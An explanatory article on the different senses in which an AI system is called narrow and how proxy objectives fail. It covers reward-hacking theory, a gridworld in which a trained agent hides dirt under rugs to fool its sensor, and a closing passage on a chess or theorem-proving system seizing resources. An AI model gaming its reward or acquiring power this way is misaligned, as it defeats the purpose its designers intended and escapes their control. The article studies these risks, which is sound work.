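# Narrow goals, restricted actions, limited knowledge and closed environments: which of them limits what an AI system can do

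## What can be narrow about an AI system?

Researchers, companies and regulators call an artificial intelligence (AI) system narrow when it handles one kind of task, such as playing a board game, translating text or sorting documents. General AI, by contrast, could turn to almost any task that a person can do. A system may have a simple goal, a short list of possible actions, little knowledge of the world, or a closed environment, and it can have any one of these without the other three. Whether a narrow system can do only limited things, and so needs little supervision, depends on which of these limits it has, although people often take the label itself as reassurance.

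The difference between these kinds of narrowness matters most for an optimizer, which is any process that searches among candidates for one that scores well. Training, evolution and a planning program that compares possible moves are all optimizers. Such searches sometimes find solutions that their designers never considered, and predicting what they will find requires knowing which kind of narrowness limits them.

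Chess programs are the usual example of narrow AI. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep The Future Human* (2025), an essay on AI policy, describes systems that learned to beat people at chess as "highly specialized and limited to narrow domains". The everyday version of this claim, "it only plays chess", has at least four meanings.

### Four readings of "it only plays chess"

Someone who calls a chess program narrow may mean that its goal is simple, because it ranks finished games as won, drawn or lost and assigns no value to anything else. They may mean that its actions are restricted, since it must pick a legal move each turn, and White has only twenty of those at the start of a game. They may mean that its knowledge is limited, because it has no information about people, electricity or money. Or they may mean that its environment is closed, because its moves can't affect anything outside the board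 and nothing outside the board can affect the result.

An ordinary chess engine has a narrow goal, restricted actions, limited knowledge and a closed environment, so people can call it narrow without saying which of these they mean. But a system can have some of these properties without the others. If a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text) replaces the engine, the goal, the moves and the board stay the same, but the player now has a good deal of information about opponents, chess servers and computers. If this player also gets a command line on the machine that stores the position, it can edit the file that holds the board, though its goal is still only to win at chess. If instead the ordinary engine stays the same except that its goal is now to keep a paying customer at the board for as long as possible, it will pick different moves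 from the same list.

### The parts of a decision problem

The theory of sequential decisions has terms that distinguish these cases. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the version used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The learner repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a reward, and it gradually learns which actions in which situations bring the most reward over time.

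A problem of this kind has five parts. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In chess, that means the position, whose turn it is, and a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has already moved. An action is something the system can do in a state. A transition is the step from one state to the next, and the transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state after the system acts. For a chess program, this rule includes the opponent's reply. An observation is what the system receives about the state. A chess program sees the whole state, but a poker program can't see the other players' cards. The reward is a number the system receives along the way or at the end, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

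T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. A strategy, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy and write as π, is a rule that gives an action for each series of observations the system might have had so far. Its value, J(π), is the average total reward from following it. The optimizer looks for a strategy with a high J. Each of the four properties can be defined in these terms.

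The *objective*, also called the goal or reward function, is the measure by which an optimizer ranks outcomes. In the notation above it is R, or J, which is defined through R. A narrow objective depends on few features of the outcome. An objective for a game may depend only on the result, while one for a transport plan that weighs travel time, cost, noise and accidents depends on at least four features. A harder objective isn't necessarily broader. "Beat the world champion" is much harder than "beat a beginner", but exactly as narrow. A deadline doesn't make an objective narrow either. "Run the city well for the next hour" has a short time limit but covers nearly everything about the city.

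The *action space* is the set of actions that a system can take at each step. People also use the term for the number of ways a whole game can go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for instance, describe the action space of the board game Go as vast, with more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. But at any one turn, a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, plus the option to pass.

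*World knowledge* is what a system has received from its designers, has learned or can infer about the world. It is the system's own model of the transition rule, the reward and the present state, and is not one of the five parts of the problem. The transition rule holds whether or not the system knows it, so two players can face exactly the same problem with very different knowledge.

The *task environment*, also called the domain, is everything that the system's actions can affect and that can affect its score. A closed environment contains only a stated set of such things. The environment consists of the actual states and transitions, which may differ from those the designer has in mind. For example, the designer of a chess program probably pictures the board but not a computer file that the program could change.

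### Reachable, found, chosen

The action space and the task environment determine which strategies are reachable, meaning that the system could carry them out whether or not anyone finds them. World knowledge and search effort, such as computing time or the number of candidates tried, determine which of the reachable strategies the optimizer finds. The objective determines which of those it chooses. If Π is the set of reachable strategies and F is the subset that the search has found, the optimizer chooses the member of F with the highest J.

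A simple example illustrates the order. A cart on a rail can move one step left or right, and it moves twice, which gives four plans: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The optimizer has time to try only left-left and left-right. It picks left-left if the score is the distance traveled to the left, and left-right if the score is for ending where the cart began. It does not try right-right under either objective because its search is too limited. If the cart loses the ability to move right, only left-left remains, and the choice of objective makes no difference. If the cart has both actions again but a wall stands directly against each side, all four plans are available, but each leaves the cart where it was.

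Narrowing an AI system's objective never removes a strategy from the reachable set, but shortening its list of actions can remove both useful and harmful strategies, whatever the objective. More knowledge or a longer search can help the system find strategies that were already reachable, but not ones that its actions and environment rule out. The reachable set can be larger than the list of actions suggests, because a program that can download and run new software has that software's abilities within reach from the start.

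The order is not strict, because optimizers usually use the objective to guide their search, rather than listing strategies first and ranking them afterward. Training usually adjusts a neural network a little at a time in whatever direction raises the score. Evolution produces the next generation from the candidates that did best, and a chess engine spends most of its time on lines that it evaluates as good. So the objective affects what F contains as well as the choice within F. A learner rewarded only for a complete proof of a hard theorem will score zero on nearly every attempt and get almost no guidance on how to improve, while points for intermediate steps might lead it to proofs that it would otherwise never find. But the search stays inside Π whatever the objective is.

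Observations affect both which strategies a system can carry out and which of those it can find. A strategy can respond only to information the system receives. Even the most skilled honest poker player cannot follow the rule "fold whenever the opponent holds two aces", because the opponent's cards are hidden. Inferring from the betting that the opponent probably has two aces takes knowledge. The simplest classification is to treat the channel that supplies observations as part of the task environment, and what the system infers from them as world knowledge.

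### Five systems compared

The table below applies the definitions to five systems. A protein-structure predictor takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. An evolved circuit is an electronic circuit whose layout comes from an artificial form of natural selection, in which a program tests many candidate layouts, here on a physical chip, then copies and varies the best. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs by itself, here with internet access. The entries for the circuit describe the evolutionary search. For the other systems, the environment listed is the one in which people use them.

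| System | Objective | Action space | World knowledge | Task environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow: win, draw or loss | Narrow: the legal moves | Narrow: chess only | Closed: board and clock |
| Translation system | Fairly narrow: closeness to good translations | Wide: any text in the target language | Wide: text on all subjects | Partly open: effects pass through readers |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: closeness to measured structures | Narrow in kind: only sets of atomic positions | Narrow: protein sequences and known structures | Partly open: effects pass through researchers |
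| Evolved circuit | Narrow: one score for the output signal | Narrow: the settings of one chip | Almost none | Open: anything that physically influences the chip |
| Coding agent with internet access | Narrow: the program passes its tests | Wide: any program, any network request | Wide: text and code on all subjects | Open: the machine and the network |

The systems differ little in the objective column. A coding agent scored by the number of tests its program passes has a goal about as simple as the chess engine's, but the two are opposites in the other three columns. A reader could not tell from the goals alone which of them could send a message to a stranger's server.

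A system can also have wide knowledge without a wide environment, or the reverse. Drexler (2019), who favors AI services with bounded tasks (tasks with limits on time, resources and scope of effect), argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still keep to a tightly bounded task. His example is translation. Broad knowledge improves the work, since a translator who knows nothing of plumbing or zoos will have trouble with the word "seal", and developers already train translation systems on open-ended collections of text. The search that produced the evolved circuit had a wide environment but little knowledge. It had no theory of electronics and didn't need one, because it tried each layout and read off the score, which was affected by everything in the chip or the room that changed the signal. If the same search ran in a software simulator,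 the simulator would be its task environment, but the objective and the list of settings would stay the same.

Several of the entries in the table are matters of degree. A translation has no effect until somebody reads it and acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a mediated environment, where the system can influence the outside world only through human intermediaries, and they place it between simulated and physical environments. A protein-structure predictor's environment can be closed during training, when it is a fixed collection of solved structures, but it becomes open when a laboratory uses its predictions to make new drugs. The coding agent's objective is as narrow as the table shows only if tests determine the whole score. A company that also trains its agent on users' ratings adds more features to the objective, though it may not know exactly which.

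### Current uses of the word

"Narrow" in "narrow AI" refers to competence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report the influential definition by Morris and colleagues (2024), which treats generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A narrow system is designed for a clearly scoped task or a limited set of tasks. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is classed as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which means it performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Breadth of competence is distinct from the breadth of a system's goals, actions, world knowledge or environment. It is closest to world knowledge, since a system does well only where it has learned something useful. But a translation system with wide knowledge would still be narrow AI, because translation is one clearly scoped task.

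European law uses "narrow" in another sense. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on high-risk systems, including those that help decide on school admissions, hiring, credit and visas. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions, one of which is that the provider intends it for a "narrow procedural task". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the phrase mainly by example. A system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for qualifies, as long as it does not evaluate the applicants. In a visa office, a system may turn scanned papers into text, file them in predefined folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents by merit, hides any of them, labels material as "useful" or "less useful",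 or suggests what the official should do next. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal traits such as reliability or work performance, never qualifies for the exemption.

These tests limit what the system may output (its action space) and how far that output can influence a decision about a person (its task environment). World knowledge is not a factor, so a language model trained on much of the public internet can qualify for the exemption when its task is filing visa documents. Under the draft guidelines, a module that performs a narrow procedural task is still high-risk if it belongs to a combined system whose joint output materially influences individual decisions. One example in the draft is agentic AI systems, which coordinate through linked actions. This rule draws the boundary of the task environment around the combined system, which stops a provider from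 splitting one consequential system into several that look harmless.

The narrowness in Article 6(3) depends largely on how the provider describes the system. The European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider sets out in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider makes the first assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. The system's capabilities matter mainly when the description is loose. If a provider presents a product as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where the product's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. The Commission's guidelines, published for comment on 19 May 2026, are a non-binding draft. The high-risk rules for these uses apply only from 2 December 2027.

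Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* also uses "narrow" to mean limited in competence, and bases a policy on that sense. Its *Executive summary* defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes that governments prevent that combination and encourage tools that fall short of it. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, the least problematic systems include an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which is "capable but narrow and very controllable". Aguirre argues that tools are not necessarily safe but are not inherently unsafe either, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

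AlphaGo is a poor guide to what makes a narrow system controllable, because it has a simple objective, a short list of moves, knowledge of one game and a closed board all at once. The auction bot is more informative. Its goal is simple and it can do little except bid, but it acts in a market, where its bids spend real money and change the prices other people pay. Describing both systems as "not general" is accurate but leaves out this difference in their environments. Aguirre's own account of how AI systems learn usefully separates achieving a goal from doing so predictably. Given a clean goal or measure of success, a system can usually learn to achieve it, but nobody can reliably tell in advance what actions it will take.

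Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four separate dimensions: autonomy (how far the system acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A self-driving car from Waymo gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. The two systems are only one level apart on generality but three apart on efficacy, which seems right because AlphaGo places stones on a board, while a car can hit someone. The ratings also show what tools add. ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model that could operate a browser and other software, both get 3 for generality, but the model with tools is one level higher on each of the other dimensions.

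The four dimensions don't match the four kinds of narrowness. Efficacy combines the action space with the task environment, so a single score doesn't show which of them limits the system. In the paper's matrix, level 3 can mean comprehensive control of a simulation, intermediate influence through human intermediaries, or constrained influence on the physical world. AlphaGo scores only 1, although the paper credits it with complete mastery of the game, because it can affect only the outcome of a game whose rules it cannot change. Goal complexity depends more on the length and branching of the plan than on the number of features the objective mentions, although the paper also counts competing criteria and side conditions. Winning at Go, for example, is a narrow objective that takes a long plan.

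This framework has no separate dimension for world knowledge. Knowledge enters indirectly, for example when access to outside sources raises the complexity of the goals a system can handle. The efficacy levels are intended as heuristics for use before deployment, and according to the framework, the same model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. A rating of narrowness therefore applies to a particular deployment, and it may no longer hold after somebody connects the model to a new tool.

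People also confuse ease of measurement with narrowness. Clicks, revenue and test scores are easy to count, but whoever optimizes them may have any amount of knowledge and any range of actions. A company that maximizes revenue pursues one number, perhaps with thousands of staff on several continents. Whether an optimizer is an agent, meaning that it makes plans and follows them over time, is also mostly a separate question. However, a measurable objective can diverge from its purpose. Engineers often use one as a proxy for what they really want, and a system may then score well on the proxy in a way that defeats the purpose, which is known as reward hacking.

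## Does a narrower objective leave fewer solutions?

An objective that specifies fewer features of the outcome usually leaves more solutions, because more outcomes tie for the best score. A simple goal removes none of the strategies that a system could carry out, though people often expect it to have one simple, predictable answer. The unspecified features depend on chance or on what helps the optimizer achieve the specified ones.

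### A count of 1,024 designs

Suppose an engineer designs a footbridge by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has handrails, lighting, a ramp and drainage. Each question doubles the number of possible designs, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the goal requires only handrails, lighting and a ramp, the other seven answers can vary freely, so 2⁷, or 128, designs meet it. A goal that requires only one feature leaves 512 designs, and a goal that requires all ten leaves one.

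All 1,024 designs remain possible under each of these goals. If the three-feature score counts how many of the three features a bridge has, then 128 designs score three, 384 score two, 384 score one and 128 score zero. A weak search could stop at any of the 1,024. Even a perfect search can't use the score to choose among the top 128, and half of those have no drainage. If the engineer cares about all ten features and the optimizer picks at random from the 128, it has a 1 in 128 chance of producing the intended bridge. On average, 3.5 of the seven unmentioned features will be wrong.

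The same count shows the difference between narrow goals and demanding ones, which few outcomes meet. "At least one of the ten features is present" and "at least nine are present" both mention all ten features, but 1,023 designs meet the first goal and only 11 meet the second. The goal "carries a 40-ton truck" is both narrow and demanding, because it mentions a single feature and perhaps only five of the 1,024 designs are strong enough. It doesn't protect anything else about the bridge, so all five designs might lack handrails.

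### Omitted variables and extreme values

The bridge count treats the ten features as independent, so each feature the objective leaves out is settled as if by a coin toss. In most real problems, features affect each other through cost, weight or time, so an optimizer can often do better on its objective by changing the features left out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the usual result in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge.org. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

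This happens because an omitted variable has a weight of zero. Suppose a delivery company scores its route planner only on travel time. The planner will accept any increase in fuel use that saves even a second, until burning more fuel no longer saves any time. If fuel had even a small weight in the score, the planner would stop when using more fuel lowered the score more than the time saved raised it. The planner has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect travel time, such as the color of the van.

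Russell's claim is also less obvious when the target is modest. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an AI system that makes widgets. Conventional production yields 10 widgets, efficient production 15 and innovative methods 30, while more drastic policies yield vastly more. A system that maximizes output will favor the drastic policies, but one that only has to make 15 widgets could apparently just run the factory efficiently.

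The post then argues that the problem returns when output varies by chance. Suppose the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The average score under a strategy is then

−variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)².

A factory that averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2 has an average score of −4. Its average output is already on target, so the system can improve the score only by making output steadier, for instance with spare machines or tighter control over suppliers. A perfect score requires no variation at all, which is very unusual for a factory. A target range of 20 to 30 has a similar effect. The average score is then the probability of staying in the range, and more control can usually raise that probability a little. How far a system would go for such small gains depends on the means available to it.

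Uncertainty can also discourage extreme choices. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, another forum post about Russell's claim, argues that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. This is true in some cases. A route planner that doesn't know whether the engine can survive at top speed has a reason to slow down, because it would lose time if the engine broke down. But uncertainty about the fuel bill gives it no reason to save fuel, because the bill isn't part of its score. In the widget factory, uncertainty about output is the reason extreme control is worthwhile.

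In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell allows that a fixed objective is enough when people can completely and correctly specify the human objectives that are relevant within the machine's scope of action. He thinks this may hold for artificial puzzles and games, but not for recommending medical treatment, where the preferences of patients, families, doctors and insurers are not known at the start. A chess engine's objective omits nearly everything people care about, but this does no harm as long as the engine's moves can't affect any of those things.

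### When features compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's observation into a mathematical model. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The attributes share a limit, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value.

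The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through states that the shared limit allows. By assumption, the robot eventually raises the proxy as far as possible, or without bound if there is no maximum.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

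Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the system starts with ad revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. If the optimizer shifts resources evenly toward the two proxy attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. By the time diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1, so someone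 who watched only the proxy wouldn't see that utility had started to fall.

The model's main theorem is that fully optimizing the proxy will push utility to or below any given level, however low, if the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes and omits at least one attribute that matters. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns or rising costs can produce this condition, because they make a trade that is worthwhile at first steadily worse.

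Without that condition, the guarantee fails. Suppose a person has two bank accounts, cares only about the total and can move money between them without fees. A robot that maximizes the first account's balance will keep transferring money from the second, overdrawing it without limit. The omitted variable, the second balance, goes to an extreme, but the person loses nothing because the total stays the same.

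How far an attribute can fall matters just as much. In the recommendation example, utility falls only from 16 to about 14.1 because the robot has no reason to push diversity below zero. Squares also grow as values become more negative, so doing that would use up resources instead of freeing them. Unlimited losses require an attribute that can fall very far while still freeing resources for the proxy. The theorem also doesn't specify when losses occur, and stopping the recommendation system halfway would have left the person better off.

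The theorem applies to any incomplete proxy, even one that includes nine of ten attributes. In the bridge count, by contrast, each additional feature halves the number of designs that fully meet the goal. The model is harsher than the count because its attributes compete for resources under a shared limit, and because the robot can reach any state within that limit, with no other restriction on its actions.

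One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy then scores the remaining attributes as the person would, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the bridge example, this would mean fixing the seven unmentioned features as they are on an existing bridge. The objective would be as narrow as before, but only eight designs would remain, one of which would fully meet the three-feature goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to get a robot to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

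Another remedy is for the person to keep revising the proxy. This cannot help in the worst case, where the robot may destroy huge amounts of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough, the person can choose the attributes for the proxy that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and revise the choice as conditions change.

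Combining the two remedies gives the best result. In each round, the proxy includes only two attributes, the one with the most to gain per unit of resource and the one with the least, and everything else stays fixed. In the recommendation example, the first round could trade diversity against ad revenue until both are at 5, and the next could do the same for well-being and engagement quality. Utility would then be 20, the highest possible. Each objective includes at most half of what the person cares about, but something outside the objective keeps the other attributes fixed, and the person changes the objective between rounds.

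### When can a proxy reverse the true ranking?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that losses are certain under particular assumptions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a loss is possible at all, and they do so for any environment with finitely many states and actions. They compare two reward functions over a set of strategies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two strategies, π and π′, such that

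J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under the two functions. In other words, switching from one strategy to the other improves one score and worsens the other. If no such pair of strategies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so one score may change while the other stays the same.

Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It can clean or skip each room, which gives eight strategies. The true reward is [1,1,1], one point for each clean room. The proxy [1,1,0] leaves out the kitchen, and the proxy [1,0,0] leaves out the bedroom as well.

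| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,1,0] | Proxy [1,0,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With the proxy [1,1,0], raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, so the pair is unhackable. With [1,0,0], the pair is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms. The proxy [1,0,0] also leaves four strategies tied for first place instead of two, and their true rewards range from 1 to 3. Even the unhackable proxy doesn't guarantee a clean house, since a robot can get the maximum score under [1,1,0] without entering the kitchen.

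A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in importance. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives the robot 1 for each room. This proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although their combined true value is only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that omitting details is safe when together they matter less than any single detail that remains. The risk therefore depends on how much the omitted details are worth, and their number is a poor guide to it.

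### Strategies that use chance

The proxy [1,1,0] becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first strategy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. Their theorem covers any set of strategies that contains an open set, meaning some strategy and every strategy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the strategies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every strategy the same value, so no proxy can be a simpler version of the true reward and still be safe in this strict sense.

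The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a robot that can choose a whole plan at random and then stick to it. If two reward functions never disagree, some plan must be best under both and some plan must be worst under both. For the cleaning robot, these are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. If the robot cleans everything with probability λ and otherwise cleans nothing, raising λ from 0 to 1 gives a scale from worst to best. Under each reward function, every other strategy has the same expected reward as some point on that scale.

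The kitchen strategy has a true reward of 1 out of a possible 3, so it matches λ = 1/3. Its proxy reward is 0 out of a possible 2, which matches λ = 0. The mixture at λ = 1/6, between these two points, has a true reward of 0.5, which is lower than the kitchen strategy's, and a proxy reward of 1/3, which is higher. The same construction works whenever a strategy matches two different points on the scale. There are no reversals only if every strategy matches the same point under both functions, and then the functions rank all strategies identically.

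This argument does not directly cover strategies that make a fresh random choice each time, such as tossing a coin at every step in a hallway instead of picking left or right once and continuing that way. For these, Skalse and colleagues describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. A strategy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so strategies of equal value lie on a flat surface. If two reward functions have different flat surfaces through the same strategy, moving in some direction from that strategy raises one value and lowers the other. An open set contains strategies a small step away in every direction, including that one, so the pair is unhackable only if the surfaces coincide.

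The theorem still applies when the comparison is limited to good strategies, meaning all those whose proxy score is within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. It also applies to strategies that nearly always take one particular action but occasionally take another at random, as many learning systems do when they explore.

Skalse and colleagues prove a different result for finite sets of strategies. Given any reward function and any finite set with at least two strategies that behave differently, there is another nontrivial reward function that is unhackable with the first but ranks the strategies differently. The theorem covers the set of all strategies that never use chance, because that set is finite in their setting. To find such a function, they gradually change the original rewards into their opposites, along a path that avoids trivial functions. At some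 point, two strategies tie just before they swap places in the ranking, and the reward function at that tie has the required properties.

The theorem for finite sets guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that the short objective a designer would naturally write is suitable. For example, [1,0,0] fails on a set of eight strategies. Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation called simplification, in which the proxy may give equal value to strategies that differ under the true reward, but may not give different values to strategies that are equal under it. The proxy [1,1,0] fails this test because it gives the attic and the kitchen different values. For some finite sets and reward functions, the only simplification is the trivial one that makes all strategies equal.

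### What the theorem means for narrow tasks

Skalse and colleagues conclude from these results that rewarding a system for one small job risks behavior that violates people's broader values. If the reward for the job is a proxy for a reward function that represents all those values, the two "will invariably be hackable". They suggest that designers may do better with other approaches, such as learning from demonstrations or reinforcement learning with constraints. They conclude that designers who do optimize a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the set of possible strategies or by controlling the optimization.

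Whether "invariably" holds depends on the environment. If a chess engine's strategies affect nothing people value, the broad reward function is the same for all of them, and the theorem makes an exception for such trivial functions. If people value only the engine's results, the two functions rank its strategies identically, which is the other exception. The conclusion applies to systems whose actions can affect other things people care about, which is Russell's condition about the scope of action.

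Skalse and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions, partly because their definition is strict. Two functions count as hackable if they rank just one pair of strategies in opposite orders, even if both strategies are poor and the difference between them is tiny. The kitchen robot and the half-hearted attic robot are one such pair. Neither strategy is close to the best under [1,1,0], so a competent optimizer would not settle on either.

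The definition is also symmetric, so it counts strategies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability. Skalse and colleagues point out that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, and that missing such a strategy is not very dangerous. They are more concerned about simple strategies of this kind, because a system might find one early in training. The designers might then come to trust the proxy and only later see the true reward fall. They suggest that a better measure might ignore small differences or account for how likely the optimizer is to encounter each strategy.

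Finally, a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem shows that a narrow objective cannot by itself rule out a bad exchange, but it doesn't give the probability of one in any of these settings. How often such exchanges happen and how much harm they do depend on the optimizer and on what it can do.

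### Adding terms and constraints

The obvious response to a bad solution is to add the missing requirement to the objective. In the bridge example, adding drainage to the three-feature goal reduces the number of fully satisfactory designs from 128 to 64. The other 960 designs remain possible but don't get the top score. A penalty also lowers a solution's score without ruling it out, and whether it is large enough to change the system's choice depends on what else the system can gain.

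In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a penalty in a small simulation. A robot works on a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and one disposal bin. It can move in four directions, vacuum up dirt, drop it off, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is a simple sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

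Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written strategies on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt and the other took it to the bin. The covering strategy had a sensor score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the bin strategy averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The sensor score was therefore almost the same for a clean room as for one with dirt under its rugs. Osei then trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor score, with some guidance toward the dirt and the bin. The trained agent covered two units of dirt and delivered none.

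Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each unit of dirt that the agent covered or was still carrying when the episode ended. Leaving aside the guidance rewards and the discount on later rewards, the original proxy gives one point for covering a unit of dirt, delivering it, or picking it up and keeping it. With the penalty, delivering is still worth 1, but covering or keeping is worth −1, less than the 0 for leaving the dirt alone. The agent trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. It could still use the rug, so the new objective changed the ranking of outcomes without removing any action. With a penalty of 0.5, covering would still have been worth half a point, and an agent running out of time would have had a reason to cover whatever it couldn't deliver.

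The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty alone. The penalized agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the other agent never received. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back toward that of the unpenalized agent. The demonstrations therefore seem to have been important for finding the honest strategy, which takes many more steps than dropping a rug. Osei also trained and tested both agents on a single layout.

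Some of the reported figures also conflict. The penalized agent had a penalty count of 1 without covering anything. Under the study's rules, it must therefore have ended the episode holding a unit of dirt, but the text describes its strategy as free of abandonment. The unpenalized agent started with 20 clean cells and ended with a sensor score of 23, which implies that three units of dirt had disappeared from view, but Osei lists only two.

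The design does support a more limited point, that added terms can correct a proxy only for the differences their designer anticipates. In this grid, the proxy total equals the true total plus the number of penalized events, because each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or kept. Subtracting one for each penalized event would therefore give exactly the true total. Osei could write this correction because the study's author had built the environment and knew every way in which the two rewards could differ. If the agent could also turn the sensor away from a dirty cell, neither penalty would apply, and the improved objective would again give full marks for a dirty room.

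Osei also derives a guarantee for a hard limit. If the agent can never exceed K penalized events, the true total is always at least the proxy total minus K. Enforcing the limit would require ending the episode or blocking the relevant actions once the agent reaches it, which removes strategies instead of ranking them lower. Osei did not train an agent under that rule.

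## Can a narrow goal call for wide-ranging means?

A narrow goal can call for wide-ranging means if a system can affect the wider world, represents that world well enough to plan in it, and scores higher by acting in it. A goal only ranks outcomes, so if a plan involving power stations or bank accounts leads to the highest-ranked outcome, it is the best plan for that goal, however simple the goal is. The best-known arguments for this use chess, which has a very simple goal.

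### The chess robot

Drexler reports a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could be a subgoal of playing the best possible game of chess. More computing power lets a chess program examine more positions, and no real machine could examine them all, so extra hardware would keep helping for a very long time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions Minsky's mathematical version, in which a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

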